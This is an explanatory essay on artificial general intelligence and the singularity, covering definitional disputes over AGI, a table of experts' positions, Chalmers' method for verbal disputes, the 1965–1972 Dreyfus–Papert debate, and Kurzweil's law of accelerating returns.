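# Artificial general intelligence and the singularity: the claims made, and why critics and proponents talk past each other

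## What the terms mean and what people disagree about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a human across a wide range of mental tasks. People have not agreed on which tasks count or how capable the system must be. Since the mid-twentieth century, researchers, philosophers and, later, company founders have argued over whether machines can match or exceed human intelligence, when they might do so, and what would follow. Some of them expect a technological singularity, a supposed point at which machine intelligence changes the world so fast or so deeply that people can no longer use past experience to predict what comes next.

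People disagree partly about what machines can do and partly about what "AGI" means. In September 2026 OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived, or might be close, with its model Astra. Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that AGI had arrived several years earlier by some older definitions. By others, AI systems still lack essential faculties. More tests of Astra would not settle a disagreement over definitions.

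### The terms

Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as playing chess. Researchers adopted the label "AGI" around 2000 because they thought their field had come to focus on narrow projects and neglect the goal of building broadly capable machines.

A system's breadth and its level of ability are separate scales. A pocket calculator, in Musser's example, is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were broad but weak. They could answer questions about almost anything, but often poorly. AGI in the ordinary sense requires both breadth and roughly human ability.

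Many people use "human-level AI" as another name for AGI, but the phrase doesn't specify which human or which tasks. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." Researchers at Google DeepMind defined "emerging AGI" much less strictly, as a system at least equal to an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. A chatbot of 2023 could meet the DeepMind standard and fall far short of OpenAI's. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024) includes both definitions, along with the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction of machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the magazine that common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks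 once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects.

Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every mental task. Early AGI researchers expected it to follow AGI, since they saw no reason why human ability should be a ceiling. The two words have since run together. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or when they mean consciousness. The usage has loosened further in politics: at the United Nations in September 2026 President Trump proposed "super intelligence" as a new name for frontier AI in general, as Sinha (2026) recounted in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*

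An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems design better AI systems and each generation speeds up the next, whereas AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability. The mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1965, and its mechanism is called recursive self-improvement. Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) that labs and investors have begun to organise around it, and one start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue it.

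The singularity, a term that Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil popularized, refers to the effect on the world. An intelligence explosion is one way it could happen. Kurzweil describes another, in which people merge with their machines, and predicts it for 2045, according to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*. Any of these could in principle happen without some of the others. For example, AGI might arrive and then improve slowly, or a system with large gaps in its abilities might be good enough at programming to start an intelligence explosion.

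### The separate questions

Someone who calls AGI "hype" might mean that it is impossible, that today's methods will not produce it, that it is fifty years away, or that the companies promising it are dishonest. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

The first disagreement is about whether AGI is possible. Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith deny that anyone can ever build it. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that lets them run inside a computer. Their second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025), published after ChatGPT appeared, keeps this core argument. Smith grants, in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will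 “never” rule the world* (2022), that algorithms can outperform humans in confined settings where rules determine everything. But he and Landgrebe think that in open environments, no engineer could build a machine that matches even a crow.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university, answered in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that they had shown AGI to be impossible in practice with current mathematics, which is a weaker claim than logical impossibility. He also noted that their argument concerns a perfect model of the human system. This seems to be the weaker part of their argument, because an engineer who wants the results of thinking may not need to copy the brain, just as a calculator does sums without modelling a person who does them.

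Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a denial that sounds similar but is quite different. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she told Scientific American. Different problems call for different abilities, and some abilities work against each other. For example, young children learn fast and flexibly but plan badly. Gopnik could therefore still reject the term even if machines overtook people at one task after another.

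People who think AGI is possible are divided on whether current methods can produce it. Agüera y Arcas says that AGI arrived with the first language models, because predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world that the skill carries over to tasks the models weren't trained for. Joscha Bach, a pioneer of AGI research, disagrees. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people do after reading far less than the whole internet.

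In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine a much more competent version of o3, an OpenAI model of that year that could search the web and use tools. The imagined version would be superhuman at chess, for instance, because it could download a chess engine. They think such a system would arguably be AGI but would probably still fail badly at many real-world tasks, and that nobody should change their plans because a company announces it.

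A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a certain level of ability, but people often don't say which level they mean. According to Cha's *커즈와일 “2032년 이후 노화 사망 사라질 것”*, Kurzweil said at a San Francisco conference in 2026 that AGI would come by 2029 at the latest. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested in 2024 that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days". Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* presents his remark alongside the doubts of researchers who think the missing pieces will take longer. Narayanan and Kapoor offer no date for AGI and expect its economic effects to take decades, as those of electricity and computing did. These forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because a capable system could exist in 2029 and hospitals and courts could still need until 2050 to reorganise around it.

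Whether people expect sudden or gradual change depends on what they think limits AI research. If research depends mostly on thinking, and machines take over the thinking, progress could keep accelerating. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that research also needs real-world data, computing power and money, which don't become available faster just because the thinking speeds up. They admit that they could be wrong and want early warning systems for recursive self-improvement.

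How quickly AI brings change is also a separate question from how large that change will be. The political scientist Yascha Mounk pressed Narayanan on this distinction in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026). Mounk agreed that the change would be slow, but he was less sure that they agreed on how large it would finally be.

People also disagree about whether the outcome would be good or bad, and what to do about it now. The gravest fear is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. But people's policy views do not follow directly from their optimism or fear. Origo's *Megvan a dátum* (2026) reported that Kurzweil, an optimist, considers an unconditional basic income necessary once machines take jobs. Narayanan also expects a transformation, perhaps on the scale of electricity, but is "strongly against"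 treating a basic income as the minimum governments should discuss. He thinks there will be time for ordinary measures such as helping people learn new skills.

### Who holds which position

The table gives the answers of eight people or pairs. Those not yet introduced are Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk since the early 2000s; Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic; Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks; Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist; and the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who, with two co-authors, called language models "stochastic parrots" in a 2021 paper. Each cell summarizes years of argument, and several of these people have changed their emphasis over time.

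| Holder | Possible at all? | With current methods? | When? | Sudden or gradual? | Good or bad? | What to do now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Yes | Yes, as computing power grows | AGI by 2029, singularity by 2045 | Step by step, at a rising pace | Mostly good | Keep building; pay a basic income |
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Perhaps, but not safely | Gives no date; possibly soon | Probably sudden | Everyone dies | Halt development by international agreement |
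| Amodei | Yes; he prefers the term "powerful AI" | Probably | Within a few years | Fast, though experiments and institutions slow it | Very good if people manage grave risks | Build, with safety tests and rules for the industry |
| LeCun | Yes, though he dislikes the word "general" | No; language models are the wrong route | Years to decades | Gradual | Good | Try new designs; keep research open |
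| Marcus | Yes | No; needs symbolic reasoning as well | Later than the companies promise | Not central to his case | Harmful if firms deploy unreliable systems | Regulate; fund other approaches |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Arguably, by some definitions | Arguably, by some definitions | Effects over decades | Gradual | Depends on human choices | Use ordinary policy; watch for self-improvement |
| Bender and Gebru | Reject the question as ill-defined | Language models do not understand language | Reject the question | Reject the question | AI companies already do harm | Hold companies to account; build tools for stated purposes |
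| Landgrebe and Smith | No | No | Never | Neither | No machine takeover to fear | Use AI where it works |

Newspapers would call the people in the last five rows "critics", but these people agree on little beyond distrust of the companies' promises. Landgrebe and Smith say that no AGI can ever exist. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "it isn't crazy" to think o3 was an AGI. LeCun and Marcus both think language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence, but Marcus signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, and LeCun opposed it. Narayanan rejects the label, and told Mounk "we're not AI skeptics".

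Some critics attack the others outright. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), a talk to educators, Watters accused people who predict extinction of exaggerating what AI can do and ignoring society's power to respond. She also criticized Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that to call AI a normal technology is to tell a story of inevitable progress and ignore the question of who has power. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves goes further and treats AGI itself as a "sociotechnical fiction", a product of imagination that gains credibility from its scientific setting. He argues that the term's vagueness helps the people who raise money on it, because nobody can check a promise about an undefined thing in an indefinite future. He may be right about the money, but explaining why people find a claim attractive does not settle whether it is true.

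The proponents are no more united. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil both expect machines to surpass people, but Yudkowsky expects everyone to die, while Kurzweil expects people to live much longer. Liron Shapira hosted a debate, *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, with the podcaster Prakash Narayanan (a different person from the Princeton computer scientist). Narayanan expects recursive self-improvement within a year and thinks that AI may already be smarter than any individual human. Shapira agrees with him about how fast the technology is advancing but fears catastrophe. Narayanan puts the probability of catastrophe at "literally zero" because he thinks many competing parties, each with data centres to pay for, will keep any single AI from taking control of the future.

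The same guest gives a 5 per cent chance that by 2050 every human will have swapped their body for a silicon one, which many people would call doom. It is hard to tell from the percentages whether the two men disagree about the future or only about what "doom" covers.

### A test for disputes about words

The philosopher David Chalmers proposes a way to tell whether a dispute is merely verbal in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), which begins with a puzzle from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then at its side, then behind it. Everybody agrees on where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so there is nothing left to argue about once the two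 senses are distinguished.

Chalmers generalises as follows. Let *S* be the sentence in dispute and *T* a term in it. The dispute is verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of *T* and their quarrel over *S* arises wholly in virtue of that disagreement. People often cannot define their own terms, so he offers a procedure that needs no definitions, the method of elimination:

1. Ban *T*, along with any undisputed synonyms.
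2. Look for a new sentence, *S′*, in the words that remain. The parties must disagree about *S′*, the disagreement must not itself be verbal, and it must be part of the original dispute.
3. If such a sentence exists, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and the parties can go on to argue about *S′*. If none exists, the dispute was wholly verbal.

Roughly, *S′* is part of the dispute over *S* if agreeing that *S′* is true would lead reasonable parties to agree that *S* is true, and agreeing that *S′* is false would lead them to agree that *S* is false.

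Suppose Ana and Ben are arguing about a chatbot that writes working code, passes law exams and drafts decent letters. Ana says it is AGI, and Ben says it isn't. We can test whether they disagree about the chatbot itself by asking each of them to predict what it will do, without using the terms "AGI", "general intelligence" or "human-level". Both predict that, given a hundred unfamiliar written tasks from ten professions, it will do most of them as well as an average adult. Both also predict that, if it works in a firm's accounts office for three months without retraining, it won't learn the job as a new clerk would. If they keep agreeing on predictions like these, their dispute is only about what "AGI" means, with Ana using it for breadth and Ben for the ability to learn a job.

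Suppose instead that Ana agrees that AGI must be able to learn a job, and expects the chatbot to do so by keeping notes. Ben expects it to still be making its first week's mistakes in its twelfth. Their *S′* is now "After three months the chatbot will do the monthly accounts as reliably as a new clerk", and whoever is wrong about it will give way. This dispute is about the world, so trying the chatbot in an accounts office for three months would go a long way towards settling it.

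For disputes of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests a special case of the method, which he calls the subscript gambit. The two sides stop using the term X and give each definition its own label. Suppose Ana and Ben are arguing over what AGI is. Let AGI₁ be a system that does most written tasks as well as an average adult, and AGI₂ a system that can also learn a new job the way a person does. Ana and Ben may agree that the chatbot is AGI₁ but not AGI₂, and then discover that their disagreement was about employment, because Ben thinks many office workers won't lose their jobs until there is AGI₂, while Ana thinks AGI₁ is enough.

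Chalmers acknowledges that the method has limits. It is a rule of thumb, not a mechanical procedure. Another word may replace the banned one and cause the same problem. If Ben now says that the chatbot does not really "understand" accounts, he and Ana must ban "understand" too and start again. With a few very basic concepts, a ban may leave the parties with no words for a real disagreement. The verdict also applies only to a particular pair of people. Ana and Ben may be disagreeing about a word even if Ana and Landgrebe, using the same sentence, are disagreeing about what computers can do.

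Part of the dispute over "normal technology" would disappear if people stopped using the words "normal" and "AGI". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Arvind Narayanan foresees AI systems to which human chief executives could hand most of their big decisions, and that such systems would be AGI or close to it. Mounk similarly complained that something on the scale of electricity still struck him as abnormal. But in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that electricity counts as normal in their sense. The two sides would still disagree about whether companies will one day reorganise so that machines take over the judgement and responsibility that people now have. Narayanan told Mounk that this was a key point of difference with many of his critics.

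Cohnitz observed in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (2020) that calling a dispute merely verbal means saying the parties should declare it over. People arguing about AGI often can't do that, because the definition has practical consequences. Chalmers grants that words matter where a law or a contract depends on them, and some government policies on AI already refer to AGI. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that writing a regulation to fit every definition of the term is "simply impossible". Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI firms also have enormous incentives to declare some near-future system to be AGI, because they have promised it within a few years and part of their valuation may depend on that promise.

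## Hubert Dreyfus and the MIT laboratory, 1965 to 1972

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, told an audience that the world already had "machines that think, that learn and that create." He and his colleague Allen Newell published the talk in 1958. It contained four predictions for the next ten years:

1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules kept it out.
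2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about how programs behave.

None of this happened by 1967. Chess took forty years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. Newborn (2020), in *The Laughing is Over*, gives much of the credit to the annual tournaments that chess programmers had held since 1970. A good candidate for the theorem is the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years when a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved it in 1996. The music prediction is harder to date because it depends on what critics accept. In the 1990s, David Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence produced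 imitations of Bach that fooled some listeners, though people kept arguing about whether they were any good. The psychology prediction failed. Computer models became a normal tool for studying thought, but psychologists still state most of their theories in words and statistics.

Simon was therefore badly wrong about the dates but, in at least two cases, right about what machines would eventually do. A critic writing in 1965 could easily be right about the timing and still misjudge what machines would eventually be able to do.

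### The argument of 1965

Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT, and his brother Stuart was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Hubert through Stuart to evaluate its AI programme, which Newell and Simon headed. He presented his evaluation in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965).

Dreyfus began by reviewing the field's work in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, where he found quick early success and then very little progress. A chess program by Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in 1960. Five government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation, and Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary, now called the outlook for high-quality automatic translation "grim".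 Dreyfus compared the field to alchemists who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent several hundred years failing to turn lead into gold.

Dreyfus thought researchers stayed optimistic because they assumed that human thinking consists of separate, definite steps, like those of a computer program, and that they only had to find the steps. He saw no evidence for this assumption, and he described three things people do that he thought such steps could not reproduce.

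Dreyfus called one of them *fringe consciousness*. A chess player in one of Newell and Simon's transcripts says he notices that a rook is undefended, and only then starts working out moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a person considers fewer than 100 positions before moving. Dreyfus thought that was far too few for the player to have found the rook by checking everything. He inferred that cues from all over the board draw a player's attention without the player examining them one by one. He also asked why a player who had been calculating unconsciously would stop at the rook and work out the rest consciously.

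*Essence/accident discrimination* means telling what matters in a problem from what doesn't. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program planned logic proofs by ignoring minor changes to a formula. But they had sorted the twelve permitted operations themselves, eight as essential and four as inessential, before the program ran. Dreyfus objected that they had done the insightful part by hand. He argued that a second program could do the sorting only if it had instructions about what mattered, which would have to come from a third program, and so on without end.

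*Ambiguity tolerance* is the ability to make a meaning just clear enough for the purpose at hand. Dreyfus borrowed an example from the translation researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for his toy box. Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could work this out, because the number of such facts people know is in some sense infinite. Dreyfus added that a word gets part of its meaning from the words around it, so a computer that needs definite meanings could not settle one word without first settling the others, which depend on that word in turn.

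He then divided intelligent activity into four kinds.

| Kind of activity | Examples | Could a digital computer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic: meaning and context don't matter | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Yes |
| Simple formal: exact rules, manageable calculation | Noughts and crosses, checkers, reading a typed page | Yes |
| Complex formal: exact rules, too many possibilities to calculate | Chess, go, difficult proofs | Only to a small extent |
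| Non-formal: no exact rules, and the situation decides what is relevant | Ordinary language, riddles, recognising distorted patterns, everyday problems | No |

Dreyfus accepted that the brain obeys the laws of physics, so a digital computer could in principle solve the equations describing it. But he said that nobody knew the equations, and that even the simplest reaction would take far too long to compute. Meanwhile, he recommended that people and computers work together. He thought a chess player who picked out the interesting part of the board and let a machine count out the moves would be a formidable opponent.

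### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, replied in January 1968 with a laboratory memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*.

Some of his objections go straight to the argument. Against the supposed circle of words and context he offered a pair of equations:

x + y = 101
x − y = 99

The values of x and y depend on each other, yet anyone who has done school algebra can find that x is 100 and y is 1. Programs can also handle quantities that depend on one another, so the dependence alone does not prove that a task is beyond them. Because Dreyfus could not think of a procedure, he concluded that none existed, a mistake Papert called the "unthinkable fallacy".

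Dreyfus had also used betting on horses as an example. The result of a race may depend on whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod or whether the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner, and a machine that leaves out such facts will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that another intelligent person will sometimes do worse too. In his view, Dreyfus had shown that machines would fall short of someone who never misses anything, but not that they couldn't be as intelligent as ordinary people.

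Papert also rejected Dreyfus's distinction between checkers and chess. Dreyfus had written that a program can explore all the possibilities in checkers "to a depth of as many as twenty moves." With only five legal moves at each turn, looking twenty moves ahead means examining 5²⁰ sequences, about 95 trillion. Papert estimated that one game would take centuries even at a few microseconds per sequence. Checkers programs were therefore skipping possibilities just as chess programs did, and the games differed only in degree.

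Papert's most far-sighted complaint was that Dreyfus ignored the capacity of computers. Even if the early programs had failed because their machines could not handle the tasks, Dreyfus had no grounds for a conclusion about machines with a thousand or a million times the capacity.

Papert also caught Dreyfus treating people unfairly. Dreyfus had quoted Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, as saying that chess machines could answer a master with textbook moves into the middle game. Dreyfus left out the next sentence, in which Wiener warned that when the machines go wrong they "commit absurdities." Dreyfus also accused Simon of announcing a program for brilliant chess in an article that, according to Papert, was about how *people* performed when they followed written rules.

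All this damages Dreyfus's proofs, but it doesn't show that a computer could understand a story or judge what matters in an unfamiliar situation. Papert admitted that ambiguity was a serious problem. He suspected that early programs failed because they lacked knowledge, not because they were computers, and that an intelligent system would need a great deal of it. His guess was reasonable, but nobody could test it in 1968.

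Other passages are simply mockery. Papert attributed Dreyfus's conclusions to "my maiden Aunt Agatha", shortened "uniquely human forms of information processing" to "UHFIPs", and followed a heading on whether computers can play chess with "Nor Can Dreyfus".

Papert also argued that Dreyfus had joined the debate out of fear. He pointed to Dreyfus's statement that intelligent machines would be "acutely embarrassing" to phenomenologists, the school of philosophers Dreyfus drew on, who start from the description of lived experience. Papert called it "cowardice" to respond to the advance of computers by filling humanities departments with people who promise that the advance will stop.

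Alan Turing had done something similar in 1950. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" he listed objections to the idea that machines could think. One, which he called "heads in the sand", was that the consequences would be dreadful, so we should hope that machines can't think. Turing thought few people said this openly but most were affected by it, especially intellectuals, because they value thinking highly and base their belief in human superiority on it. He suggested that such people needed consolation more than refutation. He may well have been right about some of them, but people who fear a conclusion can still have good arguments against it. Turing at least went on to answer the other objections on their merits.

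Dreyfus attributed his opponents' views to their psychology just as readily. He wrote that AI researchers were "blinded by their early success and hypnotized" by a false assumption, and that their optimism bordered on self-delusion.

### The game against Mac Hack

In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game at MIT to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt. Papert wrote that he had the pleasure of arranging the game, but Greenblatt said in an interview quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki that Gerald Sussman, another member of the group, had brought Dreyfus over. The wiki also reports secondhand that Simon called the game "a real cliffhanger" between two weak players.

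The newsletter of SIGART, an association of AI researchers, printed the moves. Later accounts say they appeared under a mocking headline about Dreyfus and the ten-year-old, but Papert, writing within months of the game, said the newsletter's only comment was a phrase from Dreyfus's paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess." Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction.

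Dreyfus was right about the wording. In 1965 he had reported that a particular chess program lost to a particular child, and later accounts turned this into broader claims. In the interview on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Mac Hack* page, Greenblatt recalled him saying that computers would never be any good at chess. Wall (2008) writes in *MacHack Attack* that he asserted no program could beat a ten-year-old, and according to the anthropology blog CASTAC, he believed that a computer could not beat even a child.

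Still, Dreyfus had used the weakness of chess programs as evidence that the limit of what computers could do was near, and he had put chess among the activities where programs would make little headway. Papert asked whether Dreyfus would have written the sentence had he known that a strong program was about to appear. The question is fair, because if two years of programming could overturn the evidence, it had never shown where the limit was.

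The laboratory took the game as proof that Dreyfus did not know the state of the field, and the game supports that conclusion but very little else. In *What Computers Can't Do*, the 1972 book that grew out of the RAND paper, Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur, according to *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017). Beating a rank amateur fell far short of the world championship that Simon had promised for 1967, and it had no bearing on whether a computer could follow a conversation.

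### Who was right about what

For the first ten years or so, Dreyfus was the better forecaster. The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field in 1972 and found that most of its researchers admitted to "a pronounced feeling of disappointment". Lighthill blamed the explosive growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as its tasks get larger, a problem Dreyfus had also stressed.

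Dreyfus expected progress on two of his four kinds of activity and said why the others would stall. One commenter under the forum post *AI prediction case study 2* is therefore too harsh in giving him little credit for his predictions because he was a "baseline predictor" who always gave the same answer.

People often thought Dreyfus was saying that no machine could ever be intelligent. Papert knew this was wrong, and quoted Dreyfus's disclaimer that he denied only that digital computers could produce intelligent behaviour. Dreyfus's admirers have since narrowed the claim further, to programs that follow explicit rules. Those programs were his main target, but in 1965 he wrote that progress on non-formal activities "must await computers of an entirely different sort", and today's AI systems run on digital computers.

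They do so with neural networks, a method that both Dreyfus and Papert misjudged. A neural network is a web of simple units that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them, so nobody has to write rules for the task. Frank Rosenblatt was training small ones in the 1950s. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, an essay Hubert Dreyfus wrote with Stuart Dreyfus in the 1980s, blames Papert and his MIT colleague Marvin Minsky for nearly killing this research. In their 1969 book on Rosenblatt's machines, Minsky and Papert proved that single-layer networks have severe limits, and offered the "intuitive judgment" that adding more layers, as modern networks do, would be "sterile". Papert had labelled this a guess and called for more research, but he made much the same mistake he had found in Dreyfus. Dreyfus had seen in 1965 that a digital computer might imitate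 a brain without using rules for thinking, but he considered only a full simulation of the brain's physics, which he dismissed as too slow. Far cruder networks, running on far bigger computers, have turned out to be able to do a great deal.

Machines have now passed most of the specific limits Dreyfus described. Deep Blue won at chess largely by counting out moves, at some 200 million positions a second, so winning did not require fringe consciousness. Later programs came closer to what Dreyfus had described. Wollowski (2024) points out in the lecture slides *Alchemy and AI* that AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself go, uses pattern recognition to judge positions. Wollowski also says that neural networks outperform people in three of the four fields Dreyfus surveyed, all but problem solving. That overstates the quality of machine translation, and since 2024 the exception for problem solving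 has become harder to defend for well-defined problems in mathematics and programming.

Dreyfus's argument was stronger about people than about machines. Few psychologists would now say that a chess master spots a weak rook by unconsciously running through a list. But how humans think doesn't settle what machines can do.

The limit still in dispute is how well machines can handle open-ended situations, where nobody has said in advance which facts matter. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor still had doubts of this kind about a hypothetical improved version of o3. Dreyfus has also found new readers among people uneasy about AI, many drawn by the legend that MIT researchers refused to eat lunch with him. In *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, an essay sympathetic to Papert, Stager and Martinez warn these readers against treating the errors of today's language models as permanent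 limits. They also call it "disingenuous" to use Dreyfus's arguments against generative AI at all, since he was attacking an older kind of program. This second point goes too far, because his question about open-ended situations applies to any system, even though his proofs don't carry over.

The trial in Ana and Ben's accounts office could help to answer it, if someone recorded whether the chatbot noticed a fact that nobody had thought to tell it, like the jockey's quarrel. Papert's objection that people miss such facts too would also apply here, so the test would have to compare how often the chatbot and people miss them. Critics could still answer every success by demanding "one more line of proof", as Papert put it. This is now usually called moving the goalposts.

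## Ray Kurzweil's singularity and the comparison with religion

Papert had complained that Dreyfus gave no thought to computers with a million times the capacity. Ray Kurzweil built a theory of the future on that growth in capacity. Kurzweil is an American inventor who developed a reading machine for blind people in the 1970s and later worked on speech recognition. He predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity by 2045. Critics have called this a religion for more than twenty years.

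### What people meant by the word

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam introduced the word "singularity" in print in 1958, in a tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann. He recalled a conversation about how accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The words are Ulam's, though later writers often quote them as von Neumann's. Ulam's account of the conversation does not mention intelligent machines.

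Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, tied the word "singularity" to machines in the 1980s. In a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He expected this intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, as Markoff (2016) recounted in the New York Times. Vinge compared the singularity to a black hole, whose interior nobody outside can see. He thought you would have to be as clever as a superhuman being to foresee what it would do.

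Kurzweil borrowed the comparison with a black hole but made a weaker claim, telling the writer Kevin Kelly in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) that seeing past the horizon would be difficult, not impossible. He had also described the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth, but an exponential curve has no such phase. If something doubles every year, the past looks flat and the future looks steep from every point on the curve, so the curve's shape cannot determine a date. Kurzweil instead chose a threshold. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) sets the date at 2045, when the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing.

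In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted these ideas into three claims:

- **Accelerating change.** Technology improves exponentially, so people who extrapolate in a straight line underestimate the future, and people who extrapolate properly can date new inventions.
- **The event horizon.** Once minds smarter than ours exist, we cannot predict what happens next.
- **The intelligence explosion.** Minds that can improve their own intelligence will do so at a rising pace.

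You can believe any one of these and reject the others. An economist might expect computing to keep getting cheaper for a century without any machine ever redesigning itself. Someone else might expect decades of stagnation and then an explosion after a single discovery. The strong forms of the first two conflict, as Yudkowsky pointed out, because Kurzweil extends his curves past the point beyond which Vinge says nobody can predict.

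### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next. His model of computing has two quantities. *V* is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the power available:

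V = c₁W
dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to how much there already is, so its growth is exponential. Kurzweil adds that spending on computers also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself rise. He thought the historical record supported this. By his count, the computing speed that a dollar bought doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

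Kurzweil applied the same idea to progress in general, whose pace he said doubles every decade. He counted the first decade of the century as 20 years of progress at the pace of 2000, the second as 40, the third as 80 and so on. Ten decades add up to 20,460 years, hence his claim of some 20,000 years of progress in one century. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor’s “Why I Think I Will Win”*, he used the same method to get 140 years of progress in the next thirty years. Nobody has a unit for "progress", so it is hard to see how anyone could check these figures. The claims about computing are easier to check because we can look up what a computer cost and how fast it ran.

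In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess tried to show that the general claim leads to an absurd conclusion. He took Kurzweil to be saying that a twentieth century's worth of achievement would take fourteen years, then seven, "and so on". If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and infinitely many centuries' worth of progress would fit in before 2028. But if the pace doubles every decade, the intervals are about 12½, 6½, 4½ and 3½ years. They shrink more and more slowly, and progress doesn't become infinite on any date. Kurzweil had himself written that the growth rates stay finite.

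A better objection is that growth often follows an S-shaped curve, fast at first and then levelling off at a ceiling. The table compares a quantity that doubles every year with one that follows an S-curve towards a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

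After five years the two curves differ by 3 per cent, so anyone whose measurements are off by 5 per cent could not tell which curve they were on. By year 15 the curve without a ceiling is more than thirty times as high as the one with a ceiling. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold, to a million, delays the split by only about ten years.

Kurzweil accepted that progress in any single technology levels off. He said that the shrinking of transistors followed an S-curve and would run out by 2019. But he claimed that a new technology takes over each time an old one flattens, and he counted five so far: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Five in a row gives the pattern some support but does not guarantee a sixth, and progress in some other technologies has stopped. Airliners, for example, fly no faster today than they did in the 1960s. Kurzweil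 expected the sixth technology to be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes. Instead, AI advanced mostly through graphics chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once.

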